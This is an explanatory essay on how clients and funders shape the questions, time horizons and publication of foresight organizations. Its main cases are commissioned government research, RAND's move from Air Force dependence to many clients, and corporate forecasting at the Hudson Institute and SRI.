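# How a Foresight Organization's Clients Affect Which Futures It Studies and Publishes

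## What is a foresight organization, and how can its clients shape its work?

A foresight organization mainly produces studies of possible or likely futures, or tests meant to show what is coming. These organizations include think tanks that write about war or energy decades ahead, commercial forecasting firms, planning units inside large companies and, more recently, groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities. The field took its modern form in the United States after the Second World War, in large part at the RAND Corporation, a California research organization that grew out of wartime military research. By the later 1960s, science journals and newspapers were hailing "futurology" as a new science (Andersson 2012, *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*).

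Governments, companies and foundations pay for most of this work, and many of them have a stake in the answers. A client orders a piece of work and receives the result. For example, the US Air Force was the client for Dalkey's *The Delphi Method* (1969), a RAND report on group opinion. The Air Force contract paid for the report, and RAND could release it to the public. A funder supplies money, whether or not it orders specific work, so a research council that supports a university team's general program is a funder but not a client. The assessed party is the organization whose product or conduct is being judged, such as an AI company whose new model an outside group tests. One body can hold all three roles, as when a British ministry pays academics to evaluate its own scheme.

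A funder can affect which questions a study covers and which it leaves out, how far into the future it extends, and when and what the public learns about its results, methods and funding. How much influence the funder has depends partly on the type of funding.

- Core funding supports the organization's work as a whole, and the staff choose the questions. The funder's power lies in next year's grant.
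- A project contract pays for one specified question, deadline and product. It may also give the client pre-publication review, the right to read, comment on, delay or block a text before it appears.
- In a multi-client study many subscribers buy the same report and get it before the public does, or instead of the public. No single subscriber dictates the question, though it has to interest enough of them to cover the cost.
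- An in-house unit lives on the budget of the company or agency it advises. Shell's planners are the best-known case. Their client is also their employer.
- A philanthropic grant comes from a foundation or a rich donor who rarely needs the report for a decision but often has a cause. It can work like core funding or like a project contract, depending on the terms.
- The assessed party may itself pay a fee, or supply something the assessor cannot work without, such as access to an unreleased model. Dependence of this kind can arise without any money changing hands.

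Most organizations mix several of these. The mix, by kind, number and share of income, is the client base.

### Two methods that recur

The Delphi method collects expert opinion without putting the experts in one room. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial. The organizers privately send each expert the same questions, for instance the year by which some technology will exist. They then send back a summary, usually the median and the range that holds the middle half of the answers, and ask for revisions. Experts who stay outside that range have to give reasons, which the organizers circulate without names in the next round. Anonymity keeps the most talkative person from dominating the group. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) reports that on questions with answers in an almanac, the median moved toward the truth more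 often than not. On long-range questions, the only finding was that opinions converged, which doesn't show that they became more accurate. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), also written at RAND, where Dalkey worked, calls the conventional technique unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, which planners use alongside others and do not offer as a prediction. According to Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, the strategist Herman Kahn convinced the Air Force that events could have many different outcomes by writing scenarios of different paths to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, valued them because they make an analyst face details and branching points that abstract discussion skips, but he added that they may do little or nothing for the possibilities they leave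 out. Delphi has the same limit, since a panel answers only the questionnaire it is given. Who picks the topics therefore matters a great deal in both methods.

### How a payer can steer the work without asking for a false result

Clients, public as well as private, first shape the work by choosing the question. *Evaluation under contract* (2014), by a London School of Economics team (LSE GV314 Group and Page), surveyed 204 academics who had recently done commissioned research for the British government. Reports supported the policy under study in 23% of cases where the researchers wrote the research questions alone (43 reports), 50% where the department set them (80 reports), and 57% where the two wrote them together (44 reports). The gap is large, but the groups are small, and departments may be more willing to leave the questions to outsiders on policies they already doubt, so the wording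 of the questions may not explain all of it.

A client can benefit from the choice of question even when the research is excellent and the answer true. The American tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) explains that this work appealed to the industry because another cause of lung cancer complicated the case against cigarettes. Similarly, an oil company that orders a study of demand under three rates of economic growth will get an honest study that leaves out the effect of a carbon tax.

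Clients can next influence the specification, the document that sets samples, comparisons and measures. In two cases from the LSE survey, they did so without anyone falsifying numbers. One academic was running an experiment for a department that would not allow a comparison with a realistic control group, and considered the eventual answer "not worth having." In the other case, officials replaced the entire sample of case studies, which gave more weight to people sympathetic to the policy.

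Deadlines and budgets then limit which methods a team can use. Cox and Barbrook-Johnson (2021) list tight funding and unhelpful timeframes among the obstacles to good evaluation, and 47% of the LSE respondents agreed that cost plays too large a part when government decides what research it wants, while 23% disagreed. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, use the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry money can bias a field without corrupting any individual researcher. Around 1980, cardiologists could judge drugs for irregular heartbeat by whether they steadied the heartbeat, which took days or weeks to show, or by whether patients lived, which took years and cost far more. Manufacturers paid for studies of the quick measure. A large trial later showed that the drugs sharply increased the odds of dying. Deadlines also affect how far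 ahead a foresight team looks. A team with four months will tend to extend current trends, because a serious set of alternatives for 2050 takes longer to build, and a client who has to choose a factory site by spring may not want one anyway.

Clients can also influence a study after the research is done, by controlling what is published. In the LSE survey, 33% of respondents said that the commissioning body had asked for one or two substantial changes to their findings, and 19% reported more than two. Of the 89 academics who answered a follow-up question about such requests, 74% compromised, 20% complied and 5% refused. Yet the reports that drew these requests were not noticeably more favorable to the government than the rest. Many respondents said they gave way on wording but not on substance, though one would expect researchers to describe themselves this way. Blocking a study gives a client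 more control than editing it. In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, gave the example of 19 industry-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain, seven of which were never published.

Hiring and contract renewal affect an organization's work more slowly, and their influence is harder to see. Winkle, one of the cardiologists above, had industry money until he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. The companies then canceled his contracts. Researchers who kept using the quick measure kept their funding, published a great deal, wrote the textbooks and sat on the advisory panels. Holman and Bruner stress that these researchers held their views before any company hired them. A foresight organization can change in the same way. A director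 who hopes for a renewal may recruit people whose interests suit the client, and ten years later the staff sincerely believe that the client's questions are the interesting ones.

Holman and Bruner's simulation reproduces the drift even though money cannot sway its researchers. Twenty simulated researchers compare a useless drug with no treatment, using methods that differ slightly in how much they favor the drug. A company funds only the researchers whose methods favor it. Funding lets them run more trials, and newcomers mostly learn their methods from the most productive researchers. The more the company spends, the less often the group reaches the right answer. The money has no such effect if everyone starts with the same method. Independent grants that reward productivity can make the group even less accurate, because the company's funding has already made the researchers it chose the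 most productive.

### A worked example of the publication filter

Suppose a client commissions twenty honest studies, and ten reach conclusions it welcomes. If the client allows nine of those ten and three of the other ten to be published, 75% of the published studies reach conclusions it welcomes, compared with 50% of all twenty.

The distortion depends on the ratio of the two release rates. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, so the odds of welcome to unwelcome results among published studies are three times the true odds, and even odds become three to one. If only eight of the twenty studies had favored the client, the odds would have risen from 8:12 to 2:1, and welcome results would have made up 40% of all the studies but two-thirds of the published ones. Commissioning two hundred studies would not change the percentage. Reading the published studies carefully would not reveal the distortion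 either, because none of them contains a mistake.

Knowing that there were twenty does help, because it shows that eight are missing. The true welcome share must then lie between 45% (9/20), if all eight were unwelcome, and 85% (17/20), if all eight were welcome. That range is wide enough for the reader to see how unreliable the 75% is.

Weatherall and colleagues built a filter of this kind into a simulation. Scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policy makers listen to some of the scientists and to a propagandist, who runs trials exactly as the scientists do but reports only those in which the new treatment did badly. Everyone revises their beliefs on new evidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. The scientists can settle on the truth while the policy makers move away from it, and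 the policy makers do worse when the propagandist has a larger budget.

Small studies give the propagandist more unfavorable results to publicize. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, a single trial with a thousand patients will almost certainly favor it and leave the propagandist nothing to show, but a thousand trials with one patient each will yield about 450 failures. The propagandist can also pass on other people's unfavorable results, which are genuine and already public. This often works better and costs less than running trials. Foresight is especially vulnerable because one study of 2050 is closer to a trial with a handful of patients, and nobody can check it for decades. The model probably overstates the danger for a wary audience, because its simulated policy makers take everything the propagandist sends at face value, and a reader who knows who paid would not.

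### Why histories alone rarely prove that the client did it

When a foresight organization loses its military client, finds corporate ones and begins to write about different futures, the change of clients may be the reason. But other things usually changed in the same years and could also explain the shift.

Founders may have brought their interests and methods to new organizations regardless of who was paying. Kahn founded the Hudson Institute, and the corporate planners later approached him there. According to the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, Olaf Helmer, who developed Delphi at RAND, co-founded the institute in 1968.

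Planning also changed during the 1960s. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, observed that public and private planning agencies had extended their planning horizons, so an organization that changed clients in that decade might well have looked further ahead even with the same clients. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, describes corporate planners losing faith in numerical forecasts at the end of the decade, amid geopolitical turmoil and countercultural criticism of industrial society. Hudson began its study of the corporation's future during this period, in December 1969.

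Causation can also run the other way, when clients pick organizations that already hold views they welcome, as happened with the cardiologists. The evidence is also limited. Andersson notes that key archives of the futurists are closed, so historians have to rely on secondary sources and printed material, and the printed material omits whatever was withheld from publication.

Statistical studies do not fully avoid this problem. Studies of drugs, tobacco and chemicals show a "funding effect," a correlation between who paid for a study and what it found. *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research* (2012) points out that people often attribute this effect to bias. Bero told the workshop that such comparisons show that a difference exists but do not explain how it came about. Findings on research agendas conflict, and *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* adds that researchers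 in surveys and interviews may overlook outside influences on their own choices. The same caution applies to the LSE survey.

An experiment that assigned the paying client at random and kept everything else the same would give better evidence, because a difference in the results would come from the client. Without such an experiment, a change of client that the organization did not choose, such as one caused by a sudden budget cut, is better evidence than a change it sought, especially if a similar organization kept its old client over the same years for comparison. It also helps to know whether the same staff changed their questions or new staff brought new ones.

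The most useful document for studying disclosure is a complete list of the work a client commissioned, including work that was never published. Medical researchers approximate such a list by comparing the protocols that companies file with regulators against the papers they later publish, and by reading internal files that lawsuits have made public. Few foresight organizations file anything comparable, so researchers must rely on whatever contracts, drafts and correspondence survive.

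## What changed at RAND when the Air Force stopped being almost its only client?

RAND began with one client and an unusually loose contract. In 1945 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, wanted to keep the civilian scientists who had made wartime bombing more efficient. By March 1946 Project RAND was running as a separate division of the Douglas Aircraft Company in California. Prasad and Schneider report in *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* that Arnold and General Curtis LeMay found $10 million of unspent war funds to start it.

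Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, quotes RAND's Air Force contract as promising "a continuing program of scientific study and research" and "independent objective analyses." *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, in Invention & Technology, explains that RAND could start studies nobody had requested and turn down Air Force requests that didn't suit its staff, freedoms that few contractors have. RAND's 1996 anniversary volume adds that the founders wanted special emphasis on long-term issues. Although the arrangement was formally a contract, it worked much like core funding.

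The Air Force may have given up less than one would think by allowing RAND this freedom. According to an early RAND talk, when the Air Staff listed the long-range problems it thought suitable for RAND, RAND was already studying or planning to study most of them. The researchers may just have had good judgment. But people who join a military research project early in the Cold War mostly care about military problems already, so their client seldom needs to give them orders.

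RAND left Douglas in May 1948. Douglas's managers feared that housing an adviser to the Air Force looked like a conflict of interest and hurt their chances of winning aircraft contracts, and RAND's researchers were uncomfortable in a company built around products. The Ford Foundation helped with an interest-free loan, which Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation* puts at $1 million. In the first half of 1949, the departments for missiles, electronics, aircraft and nuclear physics received 71% of the new corporation's research budget. Mathematics received 12%, social science 11% and economics 6%.

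RAND did both secret and open work. The government kept Bruno Augenstein's 1954 report on intercontinental missiles classified for twenty years and then released it with cuts. Yet RAND called itself a "university without students," and its staff published in the journals of their own disciplines, which let them move between RAND and the universities. Hounshell credits the mathematician Richard Bellman with about 250 papers and 75 unclassified memoranda by 1962, most of which appeared in the open literature.

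The Atomic Energy Commission became the main funder of RAND's nuclear physicists in the early 1950s, and its security rules eventually isolated them from the rest of RAND. This isolation could affect research even if no one altered a finding, because RAND got many of its ideas by having people from different fields work on the same problem.

### Counting who paid

The published figures on RAND's money and work seem to conflict until one looks at what each of them counts.

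| When | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Air Force 95% | Outside funding | Prasad and Schneider |
| 1950s | Air Force 56%, other sponsors 7% | RAND's work | Prasad and Schneider |
| 1959 | Air Force 68% | Outside funding | Prasad and Schneider |
| 1972 | Social science almost half | Projects | Prasad and Schneider |
| Late 1970s | Domestic policy equal to national security | Research spending | Hounshell |
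| 1980s | National security eventually about 80% | Budget | Hounshell |

The 56% and 7% come from Bruce L. R. Smith's 1966 book on RAND. Prasad and Schneider describe the remaining 37% of the work as RAND's own agenda. If only the sponsored 63% brought in money, the Air Force supplied 56/63, or 89%, of outside funding. If the Air Force also paid for the other 37%, its share was 93%. Both results lie between 95% and 68%, so the figures are compatible, and they suggest that most of the fall came late in the decade.

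Prasad and Schneider think profits on contracts paid for the 37% of its work that RAND chose itself. That would have required about 59 cents of profit on every dollar of sponsored work, which seems far too much for a nonprofit working for the government. More likely, the Air Force contract covered most of the self-chosen work directly, since the contract let RAND start its own studies. If so, RAND got about nine-tenths of its money from one client for much of the decade and still chose more than a third of its own work.

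Social science made up almost half of RAND's projects by 1972, but spending on domestic research did not match spending on military research until several years later. The domestic projects were probably smaller on average, though "social science" and "domestic research" may not cover quite the same work.

### Disagreeing with the Air Force

RAND's first large study for the Air Force went badly. Edwin Paxson's team compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find the cheapest way to do the most damage to the Soviet Union. Air Force officers, most of them pilots, hoped for a bomber far more advanced than existing aircraft, but Paxson recommended large numbers of cheap planes like those of the Second World War. The officers hated the study, with some reason, because it assumed a single strike and ignored how little bomb material the United States had.

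The study that made RAND famous began in 1951, when the Air Force asked where to put new overseas bases for its bombers. Air Force planners assumed that the bombers would take off before any Soviet attack arrived, but Albert Wohlstetter's team asked what would survive a surprise attack. Their report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), advised keeping the bombers at scattered bases in the United States and refueling them in the air. LeMay, who by then led the Strategic Air Command, resisted, partly because the plan threatened his control of the bombers. Wohlstetter went over LeMay's head to the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who accepted the recommendations.

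RAND's contract gave Wohlstetter's team about three years and the freedom to change the question. A project contract would probably have produced a competent map of overseas bases. Still, Hounshell warns that writers have made too much of this one study, and compares judging RAND by it to describing an elephant from its tail.

RAND's conclusions displeased the Air Force on other occasions too. The Air Force commissioned a study of Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, to show that its own bombers were better, but RAND found that the missile was. In 1959 RAND questioned the value of the B-70, a bomber the Air Force wanted. That year the Air Force froze RAND's budget. Prasad and Schneider presume these disputes played a part, but the Air Force's own budget had been shrinking since 1955, so the freeze isn't clear evidence of punishment.

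Some of the pressure came from inside RAND. Carl Builder, an analyst there for 27 years, wrote in its anniversary volume that people with radical ideas first had to get past skeptical colleagues and a "nervous management" worried about clients. He credited RAND's reputation for innovation more to stubborn individuals than to its research environment. His account is more believable because institutions rarely print such criticism of themselves in commemorative books.

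The Air Force also depended on RAND, and a sole client that relies on an organization's advice can't easily drop it. In 1962 Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on consultants, and Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert tried to tighten control over RAND. Frank Collbohm, RAND's president, answered that the Air Force could give RAND what it wanted or close it down immediately. Zuckert's deputy reported accepting the old terms "with a gun at our head."

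### The surrender study and the Senate

In August 1958, a newspaper article that mentioned *Strategic Surrender* led Congress to forbid a whole class of studies. The book, by Paul Kecskemeti of RAND, examined how wars had ended since 1918 and closed with some thoughts on nuclear weapons. Kecskemeti had worked on it part-time since the Truman administration. It was not secret, and Stanford University Press sold it for $5, according to the details printed with Amrine's review of the book.

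Thomas Phillips, a retired brigadier general, reported in the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* that three nonprofit agencies were studying for the Defense Department whether the United States could survive an all-out nuclear attack and fight on, and that one of them was studying when surrender would be advisable. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator from Missouri and former secretary of the Air Force, asked to insert the article in the Congressional Record. He had presidential ambitions. American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004) explains that he cared little about surrender studies as such and wanted evidence that President Eisenhower had neglected the nation's defenses.

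Eisenhower was furious that anyone in the Defense Department could have ordered such work. Officials assured senators that the studies were only theoretical. Richard Russell, a Georgia Democrat, then offered an amendment to a spending bill. It barred using federal money, under that act or any other, to pay any person or company to study when, how or in what circumstances the United States should surrender. It also cut off the salary of any official who proposed or commissioned such a study.

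Russell did not object to research on other people's surrenders, as far back as Attila the Hun, but he opposed letting the government consider its own, even in theory. William Knowland, a California Republican, told the Senate that no surrender study existed, and Leverett Saltonstall of Massachusetts tried to return the debate to what the book said, but neither had much success. Styles Bridges of New Hampshire wanted to dismiss any government employee who took part in such research. Richard Neuberger of Oregon asked whether the Senate would also ban painting the White House green if a newspaper reported a plan to do so.

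Two Republicans, H. Alexander Smith and Chapman Revercomb, said that a vote against the amendment would look like willingness to surrender, while a vote for it would imply that somebody had been planning to surrender. Several senators said they regretted the amendment but would support it anyway. The Senate passed it 88 to 2, and it became law on August 27, according to Justia's *Study or plan of surrender; use of appropriations* (2016). The ban was still in the US Code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Study or Plan of Surrender; Use of Appropriations*.

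The senators had also been arguing about the wrong study. In *More About Strategic Surrender*, a letter to an Air Force magazine that November, Phillips explained that the work on when to surrender belonged to another agency, which the article had not named. An Associated Press story had already quoted a senator's account of a briefing by a Defense Department official, according to which a general study of all-out war covered the conditions under which either side might have to surrender. So the White House was probably wrong to say that no public money had gone to studying how or when the United States might surrender. The magazine's editors withdrew their own statement to readers that there was no such study.

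Phillips also made an argument that the Senate never answered. The Army's research agency had estimated that a Soviet attack could kill between 15 million and 90 million Americans, depending on the attack and the defenses. Anyone who takes that estimate seriously has to ask whether a government should stop fighting while it still has something to bargain with. Congress didn't dispute the estimate, but it barred federal agencies from paying for studies of that question.

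Congress funded RAND indirectly and had not ordered any of the work. But its ban applied to every agency that spent federal money, so RAND could not have avoided it by finding other federal clients. A company or foundation could still have paid for the research.

The ban's effect on RAND is harder to determine. American Diplomacy treats the law as having had no practical consequences. Prasad and Schneider write that RAND's managers began to weigh how politicians might misuse a study, and that RAND grew more cautious about what it released. Both could be right, because managers can drop a subject long before the law requires them to. But neither account names a study that RAND abandoned, and a study that no one proposed would leave little trace in an archive.

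### From one public client to several

By then RAND was already looking for other money. Prasad and Schneider name eight new sources, and seven were federal: the Atomic Energy Commission, the Advanced Research Projects Agency, two offices of the Defense Department, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. The eighth was the Ford Foundation. So RAND mostly moved from one public client to several. Its history is much better evidence about how the number of clients and the kind of contract they offer matter than about what happens when private money replaces public money.

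RAND's management welcomed the secretary of defense's office as a second client, and that office changed RAND's position more than any other new client did. Robert McNamara, who became secretary in 1961, hired a group of RAND researchers, and his office paid for RAND studies that often contradicted the Air Force. Hounshell argues that this alienated the Air Force, which began building much of its own capacity for analysis.

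The same group of RAND alumni helped create a civilian market. McNamara's Pentagon used a budgeting system, developed largely at RAND, that compared the cost of different ways to reach a goal. In 1965 President Johnson ordered nearly all federal agencies to adopt it. That year Henry Loomis, a federal education official, asked RAND to study teaching techniques. Collbohm refused because he wanted RAND to stick to military analysis. But on July 14, 1966, the trustees voted to end the exclusive military focus and move into social welfare research, according to a summary on Grantome, a research grant database, of the historian David Jardini's work in RAND's archives.

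Accounts of Collbohm's exit differ. RAND lists him as president until 1967, and Prasad and Schneider attribute his exit to the disagreement over nonmilitary work. Chalmers Johnson, in *A Litany of Horrors*, dates it to 1966 and attributes it to the quarrel between the Air Force and McNamara. The two explanations are fairly compatible, because a president loyal to the Air Force was an awkward fit for a board that had watched the Air Force lose that quarrel and wanted other clients.

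Henry Rowen, an economist who had started at RAND and later worked in the federal Bureau of the Budget, took over as its head. He quickly expanded its work into domestic policy and set up a joint institute with New York City in the late 1960s. Mayor John Lindsay wanted the institute to bring Pentagon-style analysis to city agencies.

RAND learned how different its new work would be when it studied the city's police department. Scandals over drugs, corruption and brutality had damaged the department, and Mayor Lindsay asked RAND how to improve it. RAND found that when officers were charged with committing a crime or abusing a citizen, fewer than 5% of the cases ended in anything worse than a reprimand. Someone leaked the findings to *The New York Times*. Many officers concluded that RAND spoke for the mayor, and pressure from the police unions forced RAND to retract its proposals.

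In the basing study, RAND assessed the Air Force, which was also the client and the only body that could act on the advice. LeMay fought the study, but the argument ended once his superiors had decided. In New York, the client was the mayor but RAND was assessing the police, who could draw on a union, the press and years of experience in city politics, so the mayor's goodwill could not protect the report.

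### Questions, time horizons and publication, before and after

RAND began to study more social policy. Its timeline for the 1950s lists Soviet politics, Air Force costs, bomber bases, reconnaissance satellites and early artificial intelligence. For the 1970s it lists the volunteer army, terrorism, racial gaps in income, health insurance and repeat offenders. RAND produced very little applied mathematics from the 1970s and stopped in the 1990s, while its research on mathematics teaching grew. Its structure changed too. For much of its history RAND had departments for mathematics, economics and physics, and INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* describes later units organized around policy areas and federal sponsors.

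Part of that shift began while the Air Force was still almost the only client. The failure of Paxson's study and of a second large one on air defense persuaded RAND in 1951 to give up on a general theory of air warfare and take narrower problems. Researchers also had their own reasons to leave some questions behind. Charles Hitch, who ran the economics department, found game theory "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes.

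The evidence on time horizons is thinner and consists mostly of examples. RAND's first report, in May 1946, described how to build a satellite, eleven years before the Soviet Union launched one. The Air Force wanted to get ahead of the Navy and allowed only three weeks for the report, so a short deadline doesn't always keep a study from looking far ahead. RAND's domestic work dealt mainly with programs that governments were already running or might soon adopt. RAND's *Our History* describes a decade-long study of housing programs and an experiment that put 2,750 families on different health insurance plans. Long studies like these don't necessarily look far ahead, since they measured what happened to families under policies available at the time.

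Long-range thinking at RAND seems to have survived best in its work for the Air Force, where the old arrangement continued. The Air Force kept its contract with RAND, and the contract became Project AIR FORCE in 1976. During the 1970s, RAND researchers working on Air Force problems promoted combat aircraft without pilots, an idea that Builder judged at least twenty years early and that pilots disliked. The 1996 volume that describes this work celebrates the contract, so it naturally favors ideas that look good in hindsight. Even so, the example is evidence against the view that RAND as a whole lost interest in the distant future once it had more clients.

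The change had mixed effects on what RAND published. Domestic research was less bound by the secrecy rules that had restricted who could read RAND's military findings, so RAND could publish large experiments that other researchers could examine. It also reported results that complicated its own conclusions. For instance, it found that charging patients part of the cost of care saved money without harming most people, but left some of the poorest and sickest worse off. But according to Prasad and Schneider, the surrender affair and the New York report made RAND more cautious about what it released. With many civilian clients, RAND also had to think more about who might be angered by its findings.

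### Did having more clients cause the decline?

Prasad and Schneider argue that RAND lost its lead in both science and policy because it diversified its clients. Their explanation is plausible. Each new client had its own standards and its own tolerance for RAND's loose habits. Starting a contract took more work, scheduling researchers became harder, and administrative costs grew. In the 1950s a department head could receive a budget, hire an anthropologist into the mathematics department and see what happened, which is difficult to do when the anthropologist's time must be charged to a client such as a housing agency.

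However, the timing doesn't support this argument well. By 1959 almost a third of RAND's outside money came from sponsors other than the Air Force, and good work continued. In the early 1960s, Paul Baran designed a communications network that could survive a nuclear attack, which anticipated how the internet moves data. If having more clients were enough to ruin basic research, the damage should have appeared sooner. RAND's larger move into domestic policy came after 1966, and by then several other things had already gone wrong.

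RAND diversified partly because of cuts in military funding. The Air Force budget fell in the second half of the 1950s, and the Defense Department cut its support for basic research through the 1960s. If RAND had kept working for only one client, it would have had nothing to replace the lost income. Prasad and Schneider accept part of this explanation, since they also write that the generous funding of the early Cold War could not have lasted.

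RAND was also losing people. Several researchers left for NASA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency after the Soviet satellite launches of 1957. Allen Newell, who had done pioneering work on artificial intelligence at RAND, moved to Carnegie Tech full-time in 1961, the year McNamara's recruits went to Washington. Nathan Leites, whose book on Soviet decision-making had inspired many colleagues, left for the University of Chicago in 1962. By then Herman Kahn had already left to found the Hudson Institute. All of them left before the trustees voted to diversify, though some may have gone because the atmosphere was already changing.

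RAND also faced more competition. It had few rivals in 1946, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* counted more than 350 nonprofit organizations founded between the end of the war and 1961, most of them working on missile, electronic or atomic technology. The Air Force gave the management of its intercontinental missile program to a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, and developed more research capacity of its own. RAND might have stood out less even if it had kept its old client and methods.

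Whether RAND declined in the 1970s also depends on which work a reader values. RAND stopped producing famous mathematics, but it ran large studies of housing and health insurance. By RAND's account, the housing study helped lay the groundwork for federal rent vouchers, and the health insurance experiment remains the largest health policy study in US history. A reader who cares about poor families may not see a decline.

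During President Reagan's military buildup in the 1980s, national security work rose to about 80% of RAND's budget. If the mix of military and civilian work had driven out the basic science, some of it should have come back then. The applied mathematics did not, and by the 1990s it had stopped. Most of the people who had done it were gone, and new military money did not necessarily come with the freedoms of the 1946 contract. This rough test suggests that RAND's early work depended less on having a military client, or even a single client, than on broad funding that let a particular group of researchers choose their own questions.

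## What happened to long-range forecasting when corporations began to buy it?

Most of the new money at RAND came from other federal offices. Companies that wanted studies of the future usually went elsewhere. Three American institutes left enough of a record to compare their work for governments, foundations and corporations. Two of them, Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute, which opened in 1961, and the Institute for the Future, grew out of RAND. Stanford University's trustees and a group of West Coast industrialists founded the third, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), in 1946 to do research to help private business, and it later took on large military contracts.

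For a short time, all three drew on the same public money. In 1967 the federal Department of Health, Education and Welfare began paying for two centers on the future of education, at SRI and Syracuse University. Fosbrook notes that Hudson failed to win a center of its own, but Syracuse then gave contracts to Hudson and the Institute for the Future.

### Hudson and the hundred companies

Hudson began with federal contracts and some donations from industry. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hired it in 1962 to study how international security was changing and renewed the contract every year until 1972. The Office of Civil Defense, which planned how Americans would live through a nuclear attack, also hired Hudson. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office found that the civil defense office considered seven of Hudson's reports less than satisfactory. *Life* magazine later wrote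 of seven disappointing contracts out of eleven, and Fosbrook repeats the figure. But the auditors reviewed only three contracts, according to the LegiStorm summary of their March 1968 report, so the seven were reports, not contracts.

Hudson Institute's *History & Values* explains that Hudson turned to domestic, social and economic issues as military research money declined. That is probably part of the reason, but companies were paying Hudson much earlier. In May 1964 Hudson opened a Futures Program, which sold companies reports, newsletters and seminars for $5,000 to $25,000. IBM, Lockheed and Corning Glass International joined in the first year, eight years before the ARPA contract ended.

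The book that made Hudson's forecasts famous began as work for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, not for the Pentagon or the companies. In 1965 the Academy invited Kahn to join its Commission on the Year 2000, led by the sociologist Daniel Bell. The commission paid Hudson for a set of scenarios, which Kahn and a colleague, Anthony Wiener, hurriedly published as *The Year 2000* (1967). They listed thirteen trends that had already lasted for decades and extended them into a "surprise-free" Standard World, in which economies grew, living standards rose worldwide, and new technology overcame poverty, famine and pollution. They then changed some of the assumptions to produce what they called Canonical Variations. The book became an unexpected bestseller.

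Hudson used its success to sell the Corporate Environment Program, which it set up in 1970. About a hundred companies paid for it, including General Electric, Mitsubishi, Volvo, Xerox and Shell. Shell's planners first encountered scenarios at Hudson's seminars. Members received essays and books of charts and could attend meetings in the United States, Europe and Japan. The topics were very different from those of its civil defense work. When Kahn's staff briefed the managing directors of Bechtel, a construction company, they covered changing social values, the rise of Japanese business, technological crises that might slow growth, and how multinational companies should organize themselves.

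Fosbrook finds that scenarios from the corporate program moved toward "straight-line economic growth and prosperity" and lost some of the darker ambiguity of *The Year 2000*. But Kahn was an optimist long before a hundred companies paid for the program. *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) argued that a country could survive a nuclear war, and in a 1963 report for ARPA, Kahn complained that planners' calculations crowded out judgment and optimism. The Standard World of 1967 was already a story of growth. Many of the companies probably joined because of Kahn's optimism.

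The change Fosbrook describes is therefore smaller, a loss of doubt in work that was already hopeful. The evidence is also thin. Fosbrook's example is *Things to Come* (1972), a book for the general public, and the program's own papers are more mixed. Hudson Institute's *Hudson Standard World #1*, written for the program in 1974, calls itself a "largely business-as-usual projection" and forecasts high growth, but it was the first of ten alternative projections. It also has sections on changes of direction in the curves of population and world output, on political disunity, and on possible surprises. Kahn had another reason to defend growth in those years. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study commissioned by the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, officials and scholars, had warned that growth would run into shortages and pollution, and Kahn thought it ignored innovation. An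 optimist in that debate would have argued for growth even without corporate clients.

Hudson's time horizons did not simply shrink when companies began to pay.

| Year | Hudson study | Who paid | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | *A Paradigm for the 1965–1975 Debate* | ARPA | 12 |
| 1967 | *The Year 2000* | Commission on the Year 2000 | 33 |
| 1970 | *The Corporate Environment, 1975–1985* | Companies | 15 |
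| 1974 | *Hudson Standard World #1*, covering 1975–2000 | Companies | 26 |
| 1975 | *Domestic and World Trends (1980–2000)* | NASA | 25 |

Hudson looked furthest ahead for the scholarly commission and least far ahead for the Pentagon. In its first study for the companies, it looked slightly further ahead than it did for the Pentagon, and in its 1974 study for them, it looked about as far ahead as it did for NASA. Five titles are too few to establish a trend, but they don't support the idea that private clients shortened Hudson's forecasts.

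Disclosure is harder to compare. Friedman, Overholt and colleagues (1975) wrote *Domestic and World Trends (1980-2000) Affecting the Future of Aviation* for NASA, which released the report as unclassified. Anyone could buy *The Year 2000*. Members of the corporate program paid to receive its papers, though parts of the work reached outsiders. Hudson described the study in the journal *Futures* in 1970, and Kahn edited *The Future of the Corporation* (1974), which Hudson Institute's *Herman Kahn* lists among his books. *Oil Prices and Energy in General* (Kahn, 1974), a memo written for the program, ended up in the White House files of Richard Cheney, an aide to President Ford.

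Because the Office of Civil Defense spent public money, Congress's auditors could check whether it had received anything useful, and their criticism is still available. The hundred companies had no such auditor, and a disappointed member could cancel without outsiders learning why.

### SRI and the department that wanted something sooner

Willis Harman, a Stanford professor of electrical engineering, ran the education center at SRI, which had recruited him to forecast technology. He had spent several years studying LSD as an aid to therapy and believed that changes in perception could change a society's values. The center's task was to find out how schools could prepare people for the future and help bring about the futures that policy makers wanted.

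Harman's team concluded that both questions depended on a larger one, whether the values of industrial society could last. Harman thought laws against pollution or poverty would fail unless people's basic beliefs also changed. Wohlstetter's bomber study had also enlarged its client's question, but the secretary of defense could order the Air Force to follow its advice, while federal education officials had no such power over the country's beliefs.

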